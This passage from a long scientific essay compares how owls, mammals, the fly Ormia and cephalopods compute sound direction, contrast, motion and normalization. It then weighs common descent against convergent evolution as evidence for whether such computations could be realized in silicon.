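In the macaque, the pattern changed at higher frequencies. Above 200 cycles per second, a central group of preferred delays appeared, and above 400, two groups appeared inside the range. Above about 1,000, the preferred delays did not differ significantly from an even spread. The macaque therefore seems to use something like the gerbil's code for very low frequencies and something like the owl's for higher ones.

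The model fits the recordings well overall, but not exactly. The recordings came from the brainstem in some species, the midbrain in others and the cortex in the macaque. Some predicted groups didn't appear, and the cat's code changed at higher frequencies than the model predicted. Harper and colleagues suggest that cats, as predators, concentrate on sounds near the midline, but they proposed this after seeing the data.

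The owl is a more serious problem for the model, which predicts two channels for low-pitched sounds. Lesica and colleagues cite recordings suggesting that the owl keeps a Jeffress-like code even for these sounds. Evolutionary history might explain this, because eardrums that pick up airborne sound evolved separately in the ancestors of birds and mammals, more than 200 million years ago. Grothe and Pecka argue that the ancestors of birds had large heads and heard low-pitched sounds, so the time differences between their ears were large and they evolved delay lines. Early mammals were tiny and heard high-pitched sounds, so they relied on loudness, and when some of their descendants began to use timing, they adapted the loudness circuit. On this account, each lineage kept the kind of code it started with. The macaque's even spread at high frequencies is hard to reconcile with a strict version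 of that claim.

### The dispute over inhibition

If delay lines don't set the preferred delays in mammals, inhibition may, though researchers disagree about its role. Cells in the medial superior olive receive both excitation and inhibition driven by each ear, and the messenger glycine carries the inhibition. Grothe and Pecka's group proposed that inhibition from the opposite ear arrives slightly before the excitation from that ear and cancels its earliest part. The excitation would then peak later, as if it had travelled along a longer axon.

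The main evidence comes from experiments in living animals, where blocking glycine with drugs shifts the cells' preferred delays towards zero, as *Predicting the Influence of Axon Myelination on Sound Localization Precision* notes in reviewing the dispute. Inhibition from the opposite ear alone seems too weak to explain the size of this shift, and Grothe and Pecka think that inhibition from the ear on the same side accounts for the rest. *Binaural Processing Deficits Due to Synaptopathy and Myelin Defects* reports contrary evidence from a computer model, in which removing the inhibition barely changed the preferred delays. However, a model's results depend on how its builders set the strength and timing of the inputs.

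Other mechanisms could supply the delay, with or without inhibition. *Change in the coding of interaural time difference along the tonotopic axis* lists several, including differences in axon insulation, in the time sound takes to travel through the inner ear, and in how quickly the synapses from the two sides act. More than one could operate in the same cell. *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, a collaborative modelling project, still describes the existence of Jeffress's scheme in mammals as debated.

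Birds also use inhibition, but mostly to control gain. In the nucleus laminaris, GABA weakens and shortens the excitation, which keeps the cells sensitive to timing when sounds get louder. This gain control doesn't need precise timing, but cells tuned to very low frequencies also receive inhibition locked to the sound wave.

Mammals have a second timing detector, the lateral superior olive. One ear excites its cells and the other inhibits them, so they fire least when the two signals coincide. This nucleus mainly compares loudness, but *Glycinergic axonal inhibition subserves acute spatial sensitivity to sudden increases* (Franken, Bondy and colleagues, 2021) found that its cells are also extremely sensitive to the timing of sudden sounds, such as those an animal makes when it moves.

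### Coupled eardrums in a fly

*Ormia ochracea* is a small fly whose larvae grow inside crickets. The female finds a host by following the male cricket's song. Her eardrums are about half a millimetre apart, so sound reaches one at most 1.5 microseconds before the other, and she is too small to block the sound and make it quieter on one side. Yet when experimenters tethered flies on a floating ball and played cricket song from different directions, the flies could tell left from right with the loudspeaker 2° from the midline, where the time difference is about 0.05 microseconds.

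The fly enlarges the difference mechanically. A stiff but flexible bridge joins its two eardrums, which can move in and out together or rock like a seesaw, one going in as the other comes out. Sound from straight ahead pushes both eardrums equally and causes only the shared motion, while sound from the side also causes rocking. If the shared motion has size 1, the rocking has size 0.6, and the two are in step, they add up to 1.6 at the eardrum nearer the sound and partly cancel to 0.4 at the farther one.

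Cricket song has a frequency of about 5,000 cycles per second, so a delay of 1.5 microseconds is less than a hundredth of a cycle, and the pressures on the two eardrums never differ by more than about 5% of their peak. Because this difference is so small, the bridge must let the eardrums rock far more easily than it lets them move together. In measurements of the real ear, the near eardrum vibrated about four times as strongly as the far one and about 50 microseconds earlier.

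A bridge mechanically links the two ears of the fly *Ormia ochracea*. The ears also share one air-filled chamber, as Robert, Miles and Hoy (1996) reported in *Directional hearing by mechanical coupling in the parasitoid fly Ormia ochracea*. In a later study, *Tympanal mechanics in the parasitoid fly Ormia ochracea*, the same researchers pushed one side of the bridge directly and saw the other side move. This link did not depend on the air space being intact, so the air behind the eardrums does not explain it.

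Each of the fly's ears has about 100 receptor neurons. Most fire a single spike per pulse of sound, and they fire it sooner when the eardrum vibrates more strongly. A sound 2° off the midline makes the average spike time differ between the ears by about 7 microseconds, but a single neuron's timing varies by about 70 microseconds. Averaging 100 neurons with independent errors would cut that variation to about 7 microseconds in each ear, and averaging over the many pulses of a song would cut it further.

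*Cues for Directional Hearing in the Fly Ormia ochracea* (2021) examined which kind of timing the fly uses. In one experiment, two loudspeakers made the eardrums vibrate equally strongly but in opposite directions, with matching peaks 100 microseconds apart. The flies walked straight ahead regardless of which eardrum's peaks came first. In another experiment, a second loudspeaker cancelled the first cycle of each pulse mainly at one eardrum, which delayed the start of the vibration there without changing its overall strength. The study concludes that time differences in the neural response alone can steer the fly. However, the delays recorded in the auditory nerve varied widely, with a mean of 49 microseconds and a standard deviation of 126, so the timing signal available to the walking flies is uncertain. How the fly combines timing with differences in response strength is also unresolved.

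### One computation or two

Owls, mammals and the fly all use timing differences between their ears to work out where a sound comes from. In both the owl's nucleus laminaris and the mammalian medial superior olive, cells fire most when signals from the two ears coincide. But owls and mammals are both chordates, so this similarity can't support the claim that an operation recurs in distant phyla. A similar finding in the fly could, but recordings from its auditory nerves don't reveal how its brain compares the two ears. It could use a coincidence detector, or a circuit in which the ear that responds first suppresses the other side. Comparing the owl's hearing with the T4 cells of the fruit fly's visual system gives better evidence that coincidence detection occurs in different phyla, though the two animals use it for different tasks.

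Among vertebrates, the answer depends on whether one looks at a single cell or the population. A coincidence detector roughly measures how well the signal from one ear matches a delayed copy of the signal from the other. The same formula, with different delays, could describe both an owl cell and a gerbil cell. However, Franken, Bremen and Joris (2014), in *Coincidence detection in the medial superior olive*, note that it is unclear whether the mammalian cell in effect counts pairs of matching spikes or compares two continuously varying voltages. If birds and mammals differ here, only a looser description would apply to both, that the cell fires most when the signals coincide.

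Across the whole population of cells, the two codes are different representations in Marr's sense. A circuit that added up the activity of all the cells would work in the gerbil but fail in the owl. Harper and McAlpine's principle explains both codes by showing why each suits certain head sizes and frequencies, but two solutions to the same problem can still be different computations. If each code counts as a separate computation, the macaque would, oddly, perform one computation on low-frequency sounds and another on high-frequency sounds, with the same kinds of cells.

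## What is known of these operations in octopus and squid

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, a group of molluscs with large brains and camera-like eyes. If they share an operation with flies and mice, that operation occurs in three distant branches of the animal kingdom. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, say that lateral inhibition characterizes the senses of all vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the three groups in which they think consciousness arose separately. But they call the cephalopod visual pathway far less studied than those of vertebrates and arthropods. The first recordings of visual responses in a cephalopod's brain were published only in 2023.

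Most claims about these operations in cephalopods rest on anatomy or behaviour. Combining results from different species is also risky because, according to *Natural Habitat and Wild Behaviors of the Dwarf Cuttlefish, Ascarosepion bandense*, the octopus lineage split from that of squid and cuttlefish about 300 million years ago.

### From the eye to the optic lobe

Photoreceptors are the only neurons in the cephalopod retina, as *Lateralization of retinal structure correlated with behavioral lateralization in the oval squid* notes. It therefore lacks the horizontal cells and starburst cells that, in vertebrates, process the image before it leaves the eye. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes how each photoreceptor's axon runs straight to the optic lobe, a large structure behind the eye. Unless the photoreceptors act on one another directly, any lateral inhibition or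 motion detection has to happen in the lobe or beyond it.

The layout of the optic lobe suggests that it does this work. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily*, a study of cuttlefish, compares the lobe's columns of cells with those in the insect optic lobe and the mammalian visual cortex. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* sorts 98,537 cells by their active genes and finds few cell types in the retina but many in the optic lobe. It also identifies a chemical signal that seems to pass from the lobe back to the retina, and concludes that the lobe's outer layers do much the same job as the inner part of a vertebrate's retina. However, cell types and chemical signals alone can't show how a cell's response depends on its inputs.

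### Responses to light and dark

The neurons of the optic lobe are so small and tightly packed that electrodes could not isolate the signal of a single cell. Pungor, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe*, used calcium imaging instead. They injected the lobe with a dye that glows more brightly when calcium enters active cells, and filmed it through a microscope. The experimenters work with an eye and brain removed from the octopus and kept in a box of cold salt water, according to The Transmitter's *Cephalopods, vision's next frontier*.

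The experimenters showed the eye black and white spots, with radii of 3, 6 or 12 degrees, on a grey background. They changed the arrangement every second for ten minutes. They compared the spots with changes in the dye's brightness to map each recording site's receptive field, the part of the scene that affects its response.

Neighbouring sites in the lobe had neighbouring receptive fields, so the lobe contains a map of the scene. Some sites responded to light spots (ON responses) and others to dark ones (OFF responses), and most of the OFF responses came from the deeper layers. Flies and mice also have separate ON and OFF responses, and this is the best-documented similarity among the three groups. However, it only shows that they divide up signals in a similar way, and is not evidence for any of the operations discussed so far.

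The ON responses in the deeper layers also favoured smaller spots, which is the closest anyone has come to recording lateral inhibition in a cephalopod. If a site responds less to a large spot than to a small one covering the same place, the extra light must be reducing the response. Inhibition from neighbouring cells could cause this, but so could a change in the signal arriving from the eye. Each recording site was a square of tissue 20 micrometres across, which could include parts of several cells, so single neurons may not share the preference.

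The evidence from flies is more direct. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* reports that neurons receiving signals from the fly's photoreceptors respond in opposite ways to light at the centre and at the edge of their receptive fields. An equivalent test in the octopus would light the centre and edge of a neuron's receptive field separately, then together.

A press release by Molly Blancett of the University of Oregon suggests that an octopus might treat light and dark differently because an approaching predator might appear as a large dark shadow, and nearby food as a small bright spot. This idea would address Marr's question of why the system computes what it does, but nobody has tested it.

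### What octopuses notice in striped patterns

The best behavioural evidence for lateral inhibition comes from gratings. Take again the cell that weights its middle input by 1 and the two beside it by −½. If the grating's brightness varies as a sine wave, and δ is the fraction of a cycle between neighbouring inputs, expressed as an angle, the cell's largest response is proportional to:

1 − cos δ

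With very broad stripes, neighbouring inputs receive almost the same light, so inhibition nearly cancels excitation. The result is only 0.015 at δ = 10°, compared with 1 at δ = 90°, where the stripes are narrower. Very fine stripes blur together in the eye. An animal whose vision relies on such cells should therefore be most sensitive to stripes of intermediate width.

Nahmad-Rohen and Vorobyev (2020), in *Spatial Contrast Sensitivity to Polarization and Luminance in Octopus*, measured octopuses' sensitivity to contrast without training the animals. When an octopus notices something, its pupil widens and the skin around its eye darkens. The experimenters showed striped gratings on a screen outside the tank, lowering the contrast after each reaction and raising it when there was none. All six octopuses tested with brightness gratings were most sensitive at 0.3 cycles per degree, where the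 lowest contrast they noticed averaged about 3.3%. They needed more contrast to notice the broadest stripes, at 0.1 cycles per degree.

Nahmad-Rohen and Vorobyev attribute the drop at 0.1 cycles per degree to lateral inhibition, but the size of the screen could also explain it. A 19-inch screen a metre from the tank covers less than 20 degrees of an octopus's view under water, so it would have shown fewer than two cycles of the broadest grating. A pattern with so few stripes may be harder to notice even without lateral inhibition. The octopuses' reactions also depend on attention, not just vision. In earlier tests, two octopuses ignored about 31% of gratings shown at full contrast.

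Octopuses are colour-blind, but they can see polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Nahmad-Rohen and Vorobyev removed a filter from the screen to make gratings that differed only in polarization, and found the same peak in sensitivity at 0.3 cycles per degree. By contrast, colour vision in humans and in the birds, fish and insects tested stays sensitive to broad stripes. The octopus therefore seems to process polarization much as it processes brightness. Even if inhibition causes both peaks, we can't tell from the behaviour which cells supply it or whether it subtracts or divides.

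### Motion

Cephalopods move their eyes or bodies to follow moving patterns, so their brains must extract the direction of motion. *Thresholds of polarization vision in octopuses* reports that octopuses also react to expanding shapes that differ from the background only in polarization. That reaction is weaker evidence for a motion detector, because an octopus might only register that the shape has become larger. Neither behaviour can distinguish a Hassenstein–Reichardt detector from a Barlow–Levick one.

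There appear to be no published recordings of direction-selective neurons in a cephalopod's brain. The Transmitter describes the Oregon group showing drifting dots and sweeping bars to its preparations, but lists tuning to orientation and direction among the open questions. The group can now analyse single cells and reports seeing "interesting types of selectivity", but does not specify them. The University of Oregon's *What the alien brain of an octopus teaches us* (June 2026) says only that the octopus "may be" using some of the same image-processing algorithms as other animals.

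Work on cuttlefish is at a similar stage. In Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Cuttlefish camouflage*, the neuroscientist Dominic Evans says he and his colleagues are mapping the wiring of the optic lobe and have recorded from freely swimming cuttlefish as they camouflaged themselves. He sees some convergence with vertebrate vision in early processing but does not name a particular operation.

### The wiring of the vertical lobe

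Anatomists know more about the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain important for learning. It contains about 25 million neurons, roughly half of those in the central nervous system. In *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe* (2023), Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues cut a small block of one octopus's lobe into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced 516 whole or partial neurons, which received synapses at 13,434 sites.

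About 1.8 million axons bring visual and other information into the lobe. They fan out onto about 22 million small neurons, the simple amacrine cells, which converge on about 65,000 large output neurons. Each simple amacrine cell receives input from only one incoming axon, so each axon supplies about 12 of these cells. A rarer type, the complex amacrine cell, collects signals from dozens to hundreds of synapses and also contacts the output neurons. The lobe may contain about 400,000 complex cells.

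This resembles the insect mushroom body, where signals from about 50 glomeruli in a fruit fly fan out onto some 2,000 Kenyon cells, then converge on fewer output neurons. But a Kenyon cell combines about six inputs, while a simple amacrine cell has only one. If a Kenyon cell needs three of its inputs to be active at once, it can respond to a particular mixture of odours and ignore the individual ingredients. A simple amacrine cell can't detect a combination. It also fires no spikes, and its output is roughly proportional to its input. Bidel and colleagues suggest that a bundle of several hundred simple cells, together with a few complex ones, functions like a single Kenyon cell. If so, the two brains would combine information at different stages.

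*Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* found that vertical lobe cells resemble one class of fly Kenyon cell in the genes they use. This might reflect common ancestry, but the two cell types are still wired differently.

The complex amacrine cells are the most promising candidates for normalization in the octopus. They appear to monitor overall activity, and Bidel and colleagues propose that they inhibit the output neurons in proportion to it. In the fly, a single inhibitory neuron does something similar for the Kenyon cells. In the octopus proposal, however, the complex cells would subtract background activity so that the output neurons respond to the particular stimulus. This might help an octopus recognize a scene when the light changes.

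Subtraction would work well for this if brighter light added the same amount to every signal, but not if it multiplied them all. Suppose an output neuron receives excitation of 50 while overall activity is 40, and the complex cells subtract half of that activity. The response is 50 − 20 = 30. If brighter light doubles both signals, the response doubles to 60. Dividing the excitation by the overall activity plus a constant of 10 would keep the response steadier, giving 50 / (10 + 40) = 1 before the doubling and 100 / (10 + 80) ≈ 1.1 after it.

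No experiment has measured which of these operations the complex cells do, and even their inhibitory role is inferred from chemical labelling, which found GABA in what are probably their branches, and from inhibitory signals recorded in some output neurons. *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025) sorts the complex cells into five subtypes. One gets 79% of its synapses from the incoming axons, while another gets 63% from simple amacrine cells, so the subtypes may not all respond to the same pool of activity. In the study's public reviews, one reviewer asked for more evidence that particular synapses are excitatory or inhibitory.

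### Learning without the usual coincidence detector

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after intense activity. The best-known form occurs in the mammalian hippocampus and depends on NMDA receptors, which are channels that open only if glutamate reaches a cell that is already strongly excited. Each receptor is thus a coincidence detector that lets a synapse grow stronger when it is active together with the cell's other inputs.

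In the octopus, the synapses from the incoming axons onto the amacrine cells show LTP that does not need NMDA receptors. Strong activity switches on an enzyme, apparently inside the simple amacrine cell, that makes the gas nitric oxide. The gas passes back to the axon's terminal, which then releases more glutamate. Nitric oxide also reactivates the enzyme that makes it, so the change can sustain itself. *Characterization of nitric oxide in Octopus maya nervous system* cites research in which blocking the enzyme impaired octopuses' memory for things they had seen or touched. The lasting memories are probably stored outside the vertical lobe.

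This mechanism differs from the one at the textbook mammalian synapse, but some mammalian synapses have a similar one. Pigott and Garthwaite (2016), in *Nitric Oxide Is Required for L-Type Ca2+ Channel-Dependent Long-Term Potentiation*, studied a form of LTP in the mouse hippocampus that also works with NMDA receptors blocked and needs nitric oxide. It too seems to act mainly by increasing transmitter release.

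Each simple amacrine cell has only one input, so it is unclear how the octopus links two things that happen together. Bidel and colleagues suggest that nitric oxide from neighbouring active cells builds up in the space they share, and that only the combined amount is enough to switch the enzyme on in all of them. The group would then detect a coincidence that no single cell could. This is still a hypothesis, based on how closely the cells are packed.

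### Experiments that would fill the gaps

There also appears to be no published test of divisive normalization in a cephalopod, but the existing preparation of eye and optic lobe could be used for one. An experimenter would show a small spot at several contrasts, first alone and then with a surrounding ring that produces no response by itself. The way suppression changes with the spot's contrast would show whether the ring acts through subtraction, response gain control, or the input gain control that Olsen and colleagues found in the fly.

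The ring is essential because calcium dyes have a maximum brightness, so a response that levelled off as contrast rose might reflect the limits of the dye rather than the neurons. If adding the ring dimmed the response to a spot, the dye's limits would be a much less likely explanation, although measuring the exact curve would still require electrical recordings.

For motion, an experimenter could repeat the two-spot test that Haag and colleagues used in the fly. Physiologists could test the complex amacrine cells of the vertical lobe in brain slices by stimulating a few incoming axons at different strengths while recording from an output neuron, then repeating the test with many other axons active. The graph of output against input should shift downwards if the complex cells subtract, and become less steep if they divide. If the complex cells cause this change by releasing GABA, blocking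 GABA should reverse it.

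## Common descent or independent evolution

Finding divisive normalization in an octopus would help the argument about silicon more if octopuses, flies and mammals evolved the operation separately than if they inherited it from a common ancestor. An inherited operation counts as a single sample, however many species have it. Separate origins are more like repeated trials of the same problem, so if they produce the same operation, the problem itself probably had a lot to do with the result.

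Suppose, for illustration, that ten designs would work and evolution is equally likely to arrive at any of them. A second lineage that evolves independently has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the first, and so does a third, so the chance that all three match is 1 in 100. If only one design works, all three must share it. Finding the same design in three independent lineages is therefore 100 times as likely if only one design works than if ten do. But if the lineages inherited the design from a common ancestor, they would share it however many designs work, so the finding would not help decide between the two hypotheses.

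The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the vertebrate forebrain that help to select movements. Grillner, Stephenson-Jones and Robertson report that the basal ganglia are organized in much the same way throughout the vertebrates, including the lamprey, a jawless fish. Together, all those species count as only one independent piece of evidence about what action selection requires.

### How biologists tell the two apart

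One test counts the changes each explanation requires on the family tree of animals. Suppose vertebrates and insects share a trait, but five groups that branched off separately since their common ancestor lack it. If the ancestor had the trait, it evolved once and was lost five times. If the ancestor lacked it, it only had to evolve twice. The second history has fewer steps, but this isn't decisive, because a complicated structure is probably easier to lose than to evolve.

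Smith, Cumming and Goldstein (2018), in *Analyses of nervous system patterning genes in the tardigrade Hypsibius exemplaris*, apply this reasoning to the brain. Vertebrates and arthropods both have three-part brains. If they inherited this plan from a common ancestor, other groups should have it too. Tardigrades are a useful test because they are close relatives of arthropods, and zoologists disagree about whether their brains have three parts or one. Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, concluded that the wider animal tree does not fit a single origin for the three-part brain. The earliest branches of the large group that includes arthropods are small animals that live between grains of sediment.

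Biologists can't yet learn much from the animal family tree about whether neural computations were inherited from a common ancestor or evolved independently, because physiologists have looked for these computations in so few kinds of animal. Most of the evidence concerns the genes and embryonic development that produce the circuits.

Flies and mice share a set of genes involved in brain development, but this doesn't establish that their common ancestor had a brain. Some of the evidence for inheritance comes from mice that lack the gene *otx*. They develop without a forebrain or midbrain, and the fly's version of the gene partly corrects the defect. However, Hejnol and Lowe point out that acorn worms, burrowing sea animals related to starfish, have no brain yet switch on the same set of genes in almost the same order from front to back. The genes can therefore mark out regions of the body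 without building a brain.

Eisthen and Nishikawa (2002), in *Convergence*, give another example. The gene *distal-less* is active at the tips of vertebrate and arthropod limbs, in the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, and in the siphons through which sea squirts pump water. These structures clearly don't descend from one ancestral limb. The gene seems to have repeatedly evolved a role in building structures that stick out. Eisthen and Nishikawa urge the same caution about the popular claim that insect and vertebrate eyes are homologous because both need the gene *Pax-6*.

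### Old parts in new circuits

Biologists call it deep homology when separately evolved structures use genes or cell types inherited from a common ancestor. A new circuit can therefore have many old parts. For example, flies and mice probably both inherited glutamate as a messenger, but in their motion detectors it inhibits the fly's T4 cells and excites the mouse's starburst cells.

The brains of birds and mammals also combine inherited features with ones that evolved separately. Mallatt and Feinberg accept that both groups inherited a basic circuit of three types of neuron in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, and even the lamprey has this circuit. But the pallium grew large separately in birds and in mammals, and many of the connections that might support their more advanced abilities also evolved separately. Whether birds and mammals share "the circuit" therefore depends on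 how much of the wiring the term includes.

"Function" is similarly ambiguous. Matthen (2007), in *Defining vision*, borrows the term "use-function" from the philosopher Alan Love, who distinguishes what a trait is for (its use) from what it does (its activity). Traits that share a use without sharing an ancestor are analogous, like the wings of birds and insects, so a common use can't show that two animals inherited a trait. An activity can pass from ancestor to descendant and survive a change of use. If a circuit that compared two signals for steering later compared them for catching prey, the comparison would be a homologous function despite its new use. To show this, a biologist would need evidence of common descent and evidence that the steps of the activity still depend on one another in the same way. Homology of structure isn't enough, because inherited cells can take on a new activity.

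Matthen argues that ancestry also affects use. The first birds were active by day and kept good colour vision. Early mammals were active at night and lost most of theirs, and Old World monkeys later regained it in the jungle. He concludes that bird and primate colour vision have different functions, because each adapted a different predecessor to different needs. If functions belong to lineages, a chip can't share them, because it isn't part of the lineage. The argument about silicon therefore has to rely on activities, such as dividing a response by the pooled activity of many cells, which can be defined without reference to ancestry.

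### Motion vision and smell

Embryonic development provides good evidence that motion vision evolved separately in insects and vertebrates. *Gene expression mapping of the neuroectoderm across phyla* (Posnien, Hunnekuhl and Bucher, 2023) compares the two groups at the stage when the future nervous system is still a nearly flat sheet of cells. The insect optic lobe, which contains the T4 and T5 cells, develops from a different region of this sheet than the vertebrate eye, which contains the starburst cells. The two motion detectors are therefore unlikely to be modified copies of one ancestral circuit. They may still share inherited cell types or gene networks, and Posnien and colleagues leave open whether the vertebrate eye corresponds to the ocelli, the small simple eyes that many insects have besides their compound eyes.

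*Putting the “Biology” Back into “Neurobiology”* discusses the fly and mouse circuits under the heading of deep homology, but treats their similarity as a sign that the design is a robust solution to detecting motion. Shared ancestry and robustness are different explanations. If the design is robust, lineages should evolve it from different starting points. Inheritance could make two circuits similar even if other designs would work just as well.

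The insect antennal lobe and the vertebrate olfactory bulb both have glomeruli, but reviews of insect smell disagree about what to call this similarity. *Olfactory coding in honeybees* describes the lobe as convergent with the bulb. *Advances in the Study of Olfaction in Eusocial Ants* calls the two orthologs, a term geneticists use for genes in different species that descend from one ancestral gene. The embryonic evidence doesn't support a simple common origin, because Posnien and colleagues found that several genes involved in smell are active in different brain regions in insects and vertebrates.

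Even if glomeruli evolved more than once, that would not make them the best possible design. Eisthen and Nishikawa summarize a comparison of smell across phyla in which Eisthen argued that such features can reflect both adaptation and constraint, and that few are purely adaptations. Sorting axons by receptor type may help an animal tell odours apart, but axons may also form this arrangement easily as they grow.

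The best evidence for normalization in distant phyla comes from smell in the fly and vision in the cat. It's hard to see the fly's antennal lobe and the cat's visual cortex as versions of one ancestral circuit, so their normalization circuits probably arose separately, even if both animals inherited the messengers and ion channels that the circuits use.

### The central complex and the basal ganglia

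*Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia* (Strausfeld and Hirth, 2013) makes the boldest claim of common descent, proposing that the basal ganglia and the insect central complex, a set of connected regions around the brain's midline, share an evolutionary origin. Both develop from the embryonic forebrain under a similar genetic programme, and both use GABA for inhibition and dopamine to adjust activity. Damage to either disturbs movement, memory, attention and sleep.

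Fiore, Dolan, Strausfeld, Hirth and colleagues (2015) set out the case more fully in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*. A cockroach whose brain has been cut off from its nerve cord still walks forward when touched on the abdomen, but can't change direction in response to something new. A cat without its cerebrum walks normally on a treadmill but has the same limitation. Both animals have lost the ability to choose an action that suits the circumstances, which depends on the central complex in insects and the basal ganglia in vertebrates.

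The two systems also process information in similar ways. Each contains partly separate parallel loops that carry information about the senses and possible movements. In the fruit fly, one type of neuron in the central complex helps the animal choose between competing visual landmarks, while another helps it remember where to find a cool spot in a chamber heated to 36°C. Fiore and colleagues suggest that both systems use the same computations to select actions and may descend from circuits in the brain of the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates, though they call this speculation. Inheritance of the circuit itself is a stronger claim than deep homology in the sense of shared genes and cell types.

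Critics attribute the likeness to convergence. Supporters of common descent reply that nobody has explained how convergence could produce so many detailed similarities in genes, wiring and disorders. This argument would be strong if the similarities were independent of one another, but several may have a single cause. Any circuit that selects one action needs inhibition to suppress the others, and GABA is a common inhibitory messenger in both groups. Damage to such a circuit would disturb movement whatever its evolutionary history.

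Detailed similarities can also evolve independently. Eisthen and Nishikawa consider the sound-timing circuits of birds and mammals convergent, yet both contain cells that have lost their branching dendrites and receive a large axon terminal that wraps around the cell body.

Embryonic evidence partly supports the proposal. Posnien and colleagues match the front part of the insect brain, where the central complex lies, to the vertebrate forebrain and midbrain, but they deliberately make no claim about the finished structures that develop there. Researchers also disagree about how the rest of the two brains lines up. Posnien and colleagues match the vertebrate midbrain-hindbrain boundary to the front edge of the insect's antennal segment, while others place it one segment further back. *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates*, by Bridi,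 Ludlow and colleagues, identifies a gene network that defines the boundary further back in the fly. The network adds to the evidence that flies and vertebrates lay out their brains in shared ways, but acorn worms show that shared genes don't guarantee a shared circuit.

*Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila* counts the resemblance between certain steering cells in flies and mammals as further support for deep homology. It also notes that both animals must balance stability against manoeuvrability. That shared need could have produced similar cells without inheritance from a common ancestor, so here too the resemblance is not enough to tell common descent from independent evolution.

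### Shapiro's constraint thesis

According to Mallatt and Feinberg, Shapiro held that each mental capacity can be physically realized in only a handful of ways, rather than hundreds or thousands, because otherwise distant lineages would rarely evolve similar ones. He called this the mental constraint thesis, and his reading of lateral inhibition is one instance of it. His conclusion is nearly the opposite of the view that convergence seems to favour, that function matters more than material.

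He compared minds to corkscrews. A device for removing a cork has to pull, push, suck or twist it out, because hardly anything else works. Oil drills are more constrained. The bit has to rotate and be made of diamond or hardened metal, or it will cut too slowly and wear out too soon.

The two comparisons have different implications for silicon. A corkscrew is limited mostly by what it has to do to the cork, so a manufacturer could make it from any material that is strong enough. A drill bit also has to be made of something very hard. Shapiro's examples from brains often look more like the corkscrew. For instance, connections between neurons use energy, and computer simulations suggest that the arrangement that uses the least energy groups neurons into modules, with many connections inside them and few between them. The same reasoning applies to a chip, where long wires also use energy. This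 constraint restricts the layout of a network but doesn't require the network to consist of neurons.

The evidence for the thesis also depends on how biologists count convergence. They record resemblances, but nobody keeps a similar list of cases in which lineages solved the same problem in different ways. *Functional Properties and Convergence in Biology* argues that philosophers on the other side, who cite convergence as support for multiple realization, rely on biologists' broad statements about evolution, when the same biologists often claim less in their specialized work.

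Deep homology weakens the evidence further, because lineages that share genes and cell types aren't fully independent trials. Suppose in the earlier example that, if ten designs would work, common inheritance raises the chance that a second lineage matches the first from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. A match would then favour the one-design hypothesis by 2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

### Three origins of consciousness

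Mallatt and Feinberg apply the constraint thesis to consciousness, which Shapiro had left out because of its subjective side. They argue that consciousness evolved three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, and that the three groups arrived at similar solutions, including image-forming eyes, neurons arranged as maps of the body and surroundings, large memory regions, and mechanisms for selective attention. They call their position constrained multiple realizability, the view that a mental kind has few realizers, though perhaps more than a handful.

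The count of three origins depends on two criteria for consciousness. An animal must build detailed representations of the world from several senses, using pathways arranged as maps, and it must be capable of elaborate learning from rewards and punishments. Weaker criteria might give more origins, while requiring abilities found only in some vertebrates would give fewer.

The criteria also produce some of the convergence. If having neural maps helps qualify an animal as conscious, then finding them in all conscious animals can't count as a discovery about what consciousness requires. The same goes for elaborate sense organs. Other shared features are less circular, but the evidence for them is uneven. The list includes neurons that signal whether something is good or bad, but Mallatt and Feinberg acknowledge that nobody has looked for these in cephalopods.

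Their count also depends on the assumption that the common ancestor of the three groups had no brain and was not conscious. Fiore and colleagues suggest instead that the ancestor of insects and vertebrates had a brain with circuits for selecting actions. If they are right, consciousness might still have evolved separately, but from a shared starting point that could explain some of the similarities. Evidence from acorn worms favours a simpler ancestor but doesn't prove it, because the worms' own ancestors might have had a brain and lost it.

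Mallatt and Feinberg also assume that the three groups have the same mental kind, on the grounds that natural selection requires animals that compete in the same world to have the same mental states. But selection favours whatever behaviour helps an animal to survive and reproduce, and different internal states might produce equally useful behaviour. In Matthen's account of colour vision, birds and primates extract different information from light, so a shared label may not refer to a shared state.

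A simpler case of different mechanisms for one job is the escape signal in squid and fish. Both animals need to send a spike quickly along an axon. Mallatt and Feinberg give this relation for its speed:

V ∝ (1/Cₘ) × √(d / 4RₘRᵢ)

Here d is the axon's diameter, Cₘ is the capacitance of its membrane (how much charge the membrane stores at a given voltage), and Rₘ and Rᵢ are the electrical resistances of the membrane and the fluid inside the axon. Squid use giant axons 1 to 1.5 millimetres across. The fish's axons are 0.04 to 0.09 millimetres across but are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation.

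A squid axon 1 millimetre wide is 20 times as wide as a fish axon of 0.05 millimetres, so it conducts √20, or about 4.5, times as fast if nothing else differs. If myelin cuts the fish axon's capacitance to a twentieth and raises its membrane resistance twentyfold, the first change multiplies its speed by 20 and the second divides it by about 4.5, making it about as fast as the squid's. This rough calculation shows how separate lineages can reach the same result by changing different quantities. The two solutions also have much in common, since both adjust a long tube of membrane.

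### What neurons can and can't show about other materials

Convergence complicates the argument about silicon. Close likeness between two separately evolved systems is evidence that their function determined their form, but it is also a reason to suspect that only certain components can do the job. The argument therefore depends on systems that perform the same operation through different mechanisms. Suppression by a mask in the fly's antennal lobe and the cat's visual cortex is a good example, because the same equation describes both even though their mechanisms differ.

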